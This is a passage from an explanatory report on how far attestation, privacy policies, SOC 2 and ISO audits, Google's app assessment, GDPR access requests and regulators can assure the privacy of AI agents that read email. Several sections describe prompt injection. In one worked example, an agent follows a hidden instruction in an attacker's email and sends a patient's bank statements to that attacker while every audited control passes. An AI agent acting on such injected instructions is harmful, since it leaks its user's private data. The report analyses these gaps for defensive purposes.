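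How people open Muse also affects the strength of the evidence, because a program on the user's side has to compare the measurement with the list and stop if they do not match. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse is available through phone apps, a website and WhatsApp. Researchers can inspect a phone app and confirm that many people have the same version. A website can send different code to different visitors, so a check that runs in a web page from Meta gives much weaker evidence that Meta itself cannot read the data.

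### What the protection costs

Mishra gives an overhead of 0 to 7% for a large model running steadily on protected GPUs, and 45 to 70% for work that involves a lot of loading. The figures for AMD's protected virtual machines are 2 to 8% when the work mainly uses the processor and memory, and up to 60% when it mainly uses the network. Intel gives a figure of about 5% for its equivalent when the work mainly uses the processor and memory. Mishra's slides compile these numbers without describing the tests behind them, and Mishra advises companies to measure their own systems.

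Judging by the lower figures, speed is a poor reason to leave inference unprotected. Protection could slow an agent's own computer more, because that computer constantly exchanges data with mail services and websites. But it also spends much of its time waiting for them to answer, so the patient might not notice the slowdown.

### What attestation leaves open

A matching measurement identifies the software, but people still have to judge whether it behaves well. This is harder for agents than for most programs, because much of an agent's behaviour comes from a model and its written instructions. If the measurement covers the program but not those instructions, the vendor could tell the agent to collect different facts about its user without changing the measurement. Even if it covers both, no reviewer can predict from a model's billions of numbers what it will do with every email.

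Prompt injection works in protected memory too. The model would still read a hidden line asking for bank statements, and could follow it. Mishra summarises this as "The TEE protects bytes, not meaning", where TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the protected area.

The protection also does not cover data that the agent sends elsewhere. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), an essay by the cryptographer Matthew Green, gives the example of an agent that plans a business dinner. The agent has read in private messages that one guest has an allergy and is having an affair. To find a restaurant, it might send a list of facts about the guests to a search engine or to a second, unprotected model. Even if private inference worked perfectly, the company running that search engine or model would learn whatever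 the agent included.

A commenter on the essay disputes whether this applies to Apple's new Siri. The commenter says that the phone coordinates each request, the cloud models have no access to the public internet, and general knowledge comes from an index that Apple maintains. The commenter gives no sources and was unsure how Siri would then book a table. Such a design would reduce what leaves the system, but the booking would still have to reach the restaurant. Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) confirms that PCC's guarantees do not carry over when a developer's app sends data to another company's model.

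Mishra proposes including the agent's list of permitted destinations in the measurement, so that outsiders could check where it may send data. This would work well for an agent that uses only three known services, but an agent that can email anyone would need a list too broad to offer much protection.

### Trust in the chip, and in whoever can touch it

When the phone accepts the signed statement, the user is trusting the company behind the signing key. On PCC's original nodes, Apple makes the chip, writes the software and runs the service, so the evidence about Apple's conduct comes from Apple's own hardware. Apple reduces this dependence by having an outside observer monitor how it checks new servers. In the Google version, the most sensitive components need attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest or compromised chip maker should not be able to falsify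 it alone.

Chips also have flaws. Mishra notes that researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's older SGX technology and also attacked its successor, TDX, and AMD's equivalent. TDX's first public audit, in February 2026, led to five catalogued vulnerabilities. When the maker can fix a flaw in the chip's built-in software, a phone or key service can refuse to trust machines without the update.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some of the protections by placing inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. In the most serious cases, they recovered signing keys that would let an attacker produce a validly signed statement that software was running in protected memory when it was not. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

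How much that reply reassures a user depends on whom the user wants to keep out. A hacker or engineer with only remote access cannot attach equipment to a server, but the company that owns the data centre can. The hardware therefore protects well against casual access by staff, but less well against a company willing to tamper with its own machines to read the data.

Apple does plan for physical attackers. It photographs the components of its own nodes in high resolution before sealing them, fits tamper switches, and relies on non-targetability to make a single compromised machine less useful to an attacker. For the Google version, which uses Intel's TDX, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the PCC fleet. A key stolen from a machine outside the ledger should therefore be useless, but one stolen from a listed machine might still work.

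### What attestation would cover in the dentist errand

The table marks the steps where attestation could show that the agent's vendor cannot read the patient's data, assuming the hardware is secure and outsiders have examined the software. The middle column describes a system that protects only inference, as PCC originally did. The last column describes what a confidential version of Muse could cover if Meta protected the agent's whole computer.

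| Step | Only inference is attested | The whole agent is attested |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the mailbox token | No | Yes |
| Searching the mailbox | No, the mail service does this | No, the mail service does this |
| Holding copies of the emails | No | Yes |
| Running the model on them | Yes | Yes, if the model also runs in protected memory |
| Saving the fear of injections to memory | No | Yes, if only attested software can get the storage key |
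| Writing logs | Only on the model's servers | Yes, for logs that stay in protected storage |
| Choosing what to tell the clinic | No | No |
| Sending the email | No | No |
| The clinic's own storage | No | No |

A "No" in the middle column matters less if the agent runs on the patient's own phone, because the token, the copies and the notes stay on a device the patient controls. If the agent runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor could read all three even if it never saw the text inside the model.

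Neither arrangement would stop the clinic from learning about the patient's job interview. If the model mentioned the interview as the reason for moving the appointment, every measurement would still match, and the clinic would receive the email in readable form.

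## Privacy policies, audits and legal rights

In the dentist errand, the patient cannot check an attestation for much of the data, because the vendor does not offer one or the data has reached someone else. The patient can still read the vendor's privacy policy, look for auditors' reports and use legal rights to ask what data the vendor holds. These assurances come from different parties and rest on different evidence, and many do not cover the products that individuals use.

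| Assurance | Who makes it | Evidence behind it | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy | The vendor | The vendor's word | The products it names, from its effective date | Anyone |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accounting firm the vendor hires | Tests of the vendor's procedures | Chosen products over a past period, often six to 12 months | Mainly business customers |
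| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body the vendor hires | An audit of how the vendor manages security | A named part of the company, usually for three years | Often anyone, but not the audit behind it |
| Penetration test | A security firm the vendor hires | Attempts to break in | The agreed systems on the days of the test | Usually the vendor, sometimes customers |
| Google's app assessment | An authorised laboratory | Tests of the app and sometimes its servers | One app for 12 months | The developer and Google see the result |
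| Answer to an access request | The vendor | The vendor's search of its own systems | One person's data | That person |
| Regulator's investigation | A public authority | Records the authority can demand | The conduct under investigation | Whatever the authority publishes |

### How AI companies' policies changed

A privacy policy describes what data a vendor collects, why, and who else receives it. Its promises may apply to only some of the company's products. For example, Fried (2026) notes in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* that several of the privacy changes Meta made for Muse do not cover people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram.

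In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (November 2025), Tao, Pan and colleagues studied 11 model providers in five countries. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies, dated from February 2021 to July 2025, and 115 supplementary documents. For Google and Meta, they used only AI-specific documents and left out the main policies, which cover each company's whole business. The 74 versions therefore come from the other nine companies, and the study provides little evidence about the general policy that applies to Muse.

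The researchers downloaded old versions from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A program compared each version with the next, sentence by sentence, and found 3,463 edits, most of them additions. Two researchers sorted the edits by topic and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest. They also compared the dates of the edits with 18 events, such as product launches and regulators' investigations.

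The policies averaged 3,346 words, 54% longer than the average website or app policy in 2019. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, reading a typical 2025 version required nearly four years of university education. About 75% of sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes", down from 81% in 2023.

The results on length and readability are stronger than the one on vagueness. General software policies already had a vague word in 72% of sentences in 2021, so the difference is small. Counting such words also doesn't show whether a policy is evasive or accurate, since a company that shares data only in some cases has good reason to write "may". The comparison with 2019 is limited because ordinary policies may also have become longer since then.

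The most common edits concerned the data that companies collect themselves, and many coincided with a product launch. Mistral, a French AI company, had stated that it did not collect private or customer data. In December 2023, around the time of a product launch, it replaced this statement with a description of what it collected. Edits tended to come more slowly after regulators acted. OpenAI explained its legal basis for using personal data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europeans nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of X users' posts to train Grok. Tao and colleagues treat the timing as a correlation, not proof of cause.

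OpenAI and Anthropic have both added to their privacy policies that they may re-identify data, meaning link it to a person again, if necessary or if the law requires it. A de-identified chat that OpenAI keeps beyond its usual 30 days may therefore not stay anonymous.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

A user can apply the same method to a single vendor:

1. Find the version that was in force when the user connected the account, either in the vendor's own archive or in the Wayback Machine. The effective date is in the text and may differ from the date on which the archive saved the page.
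2. Save the documents that each version links to. Mistral moved its list of outside service providers from its policy to a separate site, which would look like a deletion to someone who compared only the policies.
3. Set aside the sentences that are identical in both versions, and pair each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one.
4. Read every pair, and then the sentences that have no partner.
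5. Check whether the new terms apply to data the vendor already holds.

For the third step, Tao and colleagues used a text-comparison tool in the programming language Python. It calculates:

similarity = 2M / T

Here M is the number of characters in the matching stretches of two sentences, and T is the total number of characters in both. The researchers counted a pair as one modified sentence if the score was above 0.5, and otherwise as a deletion and an addition.

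An important change can still have a high similarity score. Suppose a vendor changes "We delete chats within 30 days" to "We may delete chats within 30 days". All 30 characters of the first sentence match characters in the second, which has 34, so the similarity is 60/64, or 0.94. But the vendor no longer commits to deleting the chats. OpenAI made edits of this kind to its European policy, where it removed "may" from a statement about aggregating data and later put it back.

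Comparing versions of a privacy policy reveals changes in the vendor's promises, but not in its practices. A vendor with a broad policy can change its practices without changing the policy. For example, Meta decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis", so it could double a retention period without changing that wording.

### What a SOC 2 report examines

An auditor can check some of how a company handles data in practice. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses the company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures it uses to meet its commitments. For example, a company may require a manager to review every three months who can open customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

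The company's management chooses which of five sets of criteria the examination includes: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports*, a guide by the audit firm Linford & Co, defines each set in relation to the company's own objectives. The privacy criteria, for instance, concern whether the company collects, keeps and disposes of personal information in a way that meets those objectives. A company that promises to delete chats after five years could therefore pass by keeping that promise.

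Auditors usually test a sample of cases. If 300 employees left during the year, the auditor might pick 25 and check whether the company closed their accounts on time. Suppose the company failed to do so for 15 of the 300. A random sample of 25 would include none of those 15 just over a quarter of the time.

According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report contains the company's description of its system, a written assertion by its management, the auditor's opinion, and the tests and their results. Few members of the public see these reports, but the British cloud-hosting company ANS has put its report online. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers only the security criteria, for the period from August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2025. Its section on controls and tests is more than 120 pages long.

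The auditor's opinion on ANS is favourable, but it offers only "reasonable assurance", not a guarantee. The auditor did not examine Microsoft's Azure, which provides cloud hosting for ANS, or the security measures that ANS expects its customers to take. According to the report, people also make mistakes or get around controls, and a control may stop being adequate when conditions change.

ANS's auditor intends the report only for the company, its customers and business partners, prospective customers and regulators, provided they understand the system and its risks. The restriction makes sense because a reader who does not know what the auditor excluded could easily overrate the opinion. But as a result, people who rely on a vendor's SOC 2 badge often cannot check what it covers.

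### Which products the audits cover

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the period from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026, and includes every set of criteria except processing integrity. Customers with an account on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* can access the report. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, lists the products in scope, which include ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, the API and Codex, but none of the personal ChatGPT plans.

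Dots launched in late September, three months after the audit period ended, so the report contains no tests of the released product, even for businesses. The patient may benefit indirectly if the Plus plan shares servers and staff procedures with the audited products. An OpenClaw user who pays for OpenAI's API is slightly better off because the audit covers the API, though not OpenClaw itself.

Other vendors' audits have similar gaps. Anthropic lists its SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates in an article about its commercial products, and directs users of its personal plans to a different page. Meta describes SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits of Horizon managed services, which it sells to organisations. By early December, there was no public evidence of either audit for Muse.

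Meta has an outside assessment of its whole privacy programme, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required in a 2019 settlement. Meta says a committee of independent directors receives updates on it at least once a quarter. The assessment could cover Muse, unlike an audit of one business product, but users cannot tell from its existence how closely the assessor has looked at Muse.

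### How an agent can leak data while every control passes

Suppose an auditor finds no failures in any of a vendor's four controls. A patient then asks the vendor's agent to find a message from their clinic. The agent opens an attacker's email, follows a hidden instruction in it, and sends the patient's bank statements to the attacker.

| Control | What the auditor checked | What happened during the leak |
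|---|---|---|
| Encrypt data in transit | Server settings | The agent sent the statements over an encrypted connection |
| Limit which employees can open user data | A sample of access approvals | No employee opened anything |
| Have a second engineer approve each software change | A sample of changes | The server was running the approved version |
| Investigate security alerts within a day | A sample of alerts | No alert appeared, because the agent often sends email |

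The statements are gone, even though every control worked as the vendor had described and the auditor's opinion of those controls is still correct. The agent used a valid token to send an email, which is one of its normal functions.

The vendor could add a control against this attack, such as a rule that holds any attachment to a new recipient until the user approves it, and the auditor could test that rule like the others. A careful auditor might also question whether four such controls are enough for an agent, because a SOC 2 opinion covers the controls' design as well as their operation. A user who can read the report should therefore look for controls on what the agent sends, as well as a favourable opinion.

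### ISO certificates, penetration tests and embedded assessors

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To meet it, a company must identify its risks, choose controls and regularly review whether they work. A certification body audits this process and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks. The certificate names the part of the company it covers but contains much less detail than a SOC 2 report.

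OpenAI lets anyone view its ISO 27001 certificate, which covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. ISO 42001 is the only standard on its security page that OpenAI describes as covering consumer products. That standard concerns how a company manages its AI development and use, so it is more relevant to Dots than the other certificates are. But a sound management process is weak evidence that a particular dot's notes are deleted on time. The page also shows a badge for the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Level One, which is a self-assessment.

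In a penetration test, a company hires security specialists to attack its systems within agreed limits. This can uncover flaws that a review of procedures would miss. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* mentions regular independent third-party audits of its infrastructure, including "red team and adversarial assessments". Companies often keep the full results private because they could help real attackers. Trail of Bits' published review of WhatsApp's Private Inference is more useful to outsiders because it shows which flaws the firm found and what Meta fixed.

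In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside assessors into their companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations specialise in what models can do, how they behave and how they work internally. Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so their presence is a check on deletion or on staff access to emails only if that scope includes it.

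### Google's assessment of apps that read Gmail

Google requires an outside security assessment for apps that request restricted Gmail scopes, such as the one ChatGPT requests. This requirement covers personal plans as well, because it depends on the permissions an app requests and not on what the customer pays. Google's *Security Assessment* describes the aim as verifying that an app can handle data securely and delete it when a user asks.

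The assessment follows a framework from the App Defense Alliance, an industry group. Google decides how thorough the assessment must be, based on factors such as the sensitivity of the data and the number of users. The Alliance's *Assurance Levels* describes two levels. At the higher one, an authorised laboratory tests the app, the servers it runs on and the places where it stores users' data. An older route relied partly on developers' scans of their own code, and the Alliance told developers that it would not share the results with Google.

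An app that passes the security test receives a letter of validation. Google's *Annual Recertification* requires a comprehensive new test every 12 months, whether or not the app has changed, but a vendor may update an agent many times between tests. The testing framework draws on a general security standard for web applications, and an agent could meet such a standard and still follow a hidden instruction in an email.

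Testing deletion is valuable because few other outside checks cover it. A laboratory can confirm that the app deletes a test account's data on request. This is good evidence that the deletion function works, but weaker evidence that it removes every note and log for each user, including summaries the model wrote from several emails.

Users can infer that an app with these permissions should have passed the assessment, but they have few ways to look up the result. The Alliance opened its first public directory in May 2026 with 45 mobile apps that had passed a separate mobile assessment. The Alliance's assessments for AI applications were still under development, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026).

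Google's policy also limits what these apps may do with the data. Developers generally may not transfer it or let people read it, with exceptions for purposes such as improvements the user has agreed to, security work and legal duties. A vendor that wanted contractors to rate an agent's replies to Gmail messages would therefore need to qualify for an exception. To enforce these limits, Google would first have to find out what happens on the vendor's servers.

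### What an access request must return

The law lets people ask a vendor directly what it holds about them. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask any company whether it processes their data. If it does, the company must provide a copy of the data along with:

- the purposes for which it uses the data
- the categories of data involved
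- the recipients, or the categories of recipients
- how long it plans to keep the data or, if it cannot give a period, how it decides
- the source, if the data did not come from the person
- whether it makes certain significant decisions automatically and, if so, meaningful information about how
- the person's rights to have data corrected or erased, to restrict or object to its use, and to complain to a regulator

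The company normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. If it sends data outside the EU, it must also explain the safeguards.

Two 2023 rulings by the EU's highest court make the right of access more useful to someone with a personal agent. In one, about the Austrian postal service, the court decided that people can normally insist on the names of the recipients of their data, not just the categories. A ChatGPT Plus user in the EU could rely on this to ask which suppliers received an email. OpenAI's published list of suppliers mostly covers business products.

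In the other case, a man wanted to know who had looked at his records at a Finnish bank. The court decided he could learn when and why employees had looked at them, but normally not the employees' names. A user could therefore ask a vendor when and why its staff had looked at the user's conversation.

When someone requests their data, the vendor's employees decide which databases, logs and backups to search and which entries belong to that person. If they overlook a server, the answer will still look complete. The vendor may also leave out a de-identified chat if it concludes that it can no longer identify the person in it.

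A user can detect some omissions in a vendor's answer to a data request by first telling the agent a distinctive fact, such as that they have a parrot named Osbert. If the agent's visible notes mention the parrot but the vendor's answer does not, the answer is incomplete. A user who suspects a gap can complain to a data protection authority, which can order the company to produce records and can inspect its premises.

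The patient's friend has the same right, even without an account. But the vendor would have to find the friend's words in someone else's mailbox, perhaps with only a name or an email address to search for. Under the GDPR, providing a copy must not harm other people's rights, so the vendor might withhold notes that reveal private information about the patient. The friend would also need to suspect that an agent had read the message before making a request.

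### When a company breaks its privacy promise

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR, but Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. If a company promises not to share data and then shares it, the FTC can take the company to court, even if the promise was voluntary.

Enforcing a privacy promise can take more than a decade. In March 2026, the FTC settled a case against the dating service OkCupid over data sharing that it said took place in September 2014. The FTC alleged that OkCupid broke its privacy promises by giving the facial recognition company Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data. Inside Privacy's *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice* explains that Clarifai was not one of OkCupid's service providers, but that an OkCupid founder had invested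 in it.

Users could not have seen the transfer because it took place between two companies. The public learned of it in 2019 from The New York Times, according to ID Tech Wire (2026). The FTC alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match tried to obscure their relationship with Clarifai when the newspaper asked about it. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the agency went to court in May 2022 during its investigation. The settlement came almost four years later, more than 11 years after the transfer.

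The companies agreed not to misrepresent their data practices. They paid no fine, and the settlement does not directly address the data Clarifai allegedly received, according to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026). The parties settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The case is a reason to prefer specific promises, since investigators could compare the limits on sharing that OkCupid had promised with what it actually did. It is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the threat of enforcement, because the sharing came to light only after a newspaper investigated it, and the penalty would hardly deter a large company. Montana began investigating Muse much sooner, within three months of the launch, after several public incidents.

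### What regulators said about agents in 2026

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI, meaning AI that can carry out tasks with some independence. The risks it identified include purposes so broad that they permit almost any use of data, agents that process more information than a task needs, and the concentration of personal information in assistants. William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, said the public "needs assurances their personal information is secure and well managed" (ICO, 2026). The report is explicitly not formal guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*).

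Spain's regulator, the AEPD, followed in February with *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026). According to Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the AEPD expects the organisation responsible for an agent to design and document the agent's data flows. If vendors kept such records, auditors could compare them with the traffic on the vendors' servers, and vendors would find it harder to omit recipients when answering access requests.

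Ireland's Data Protection Commission has a larger role because it leads EU supervision of many technology companies. In September, it reported a significant rise in its dealings with companies over AI and expected more cases about agents (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). On December 4, it announced that several companies that had planned to train models on data extracted from private messages by agents and similar tools had committed not to do so. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion into the privacy of users and non-users, and says it does not comply with the GDPR.

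The regulator learned of these plans by dealing directly with the companies, and it obtained a change that users could not have made in their settings. The commitments also help people such as the patient's friend, who have no training setting to turn off.

The Commission did not name the companies, so the patient cannot tell whether a particular agent's vendor is among them. Its statement covers only training, so a company could keep its commitment and still store the friend's message for years or let staff read it. Several companies have also agreed not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health information, but the Commission is still negotiating on this and other issues. It has promised to monitor the commitments and take further action where necessary, so a company that breaks one would risk a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.
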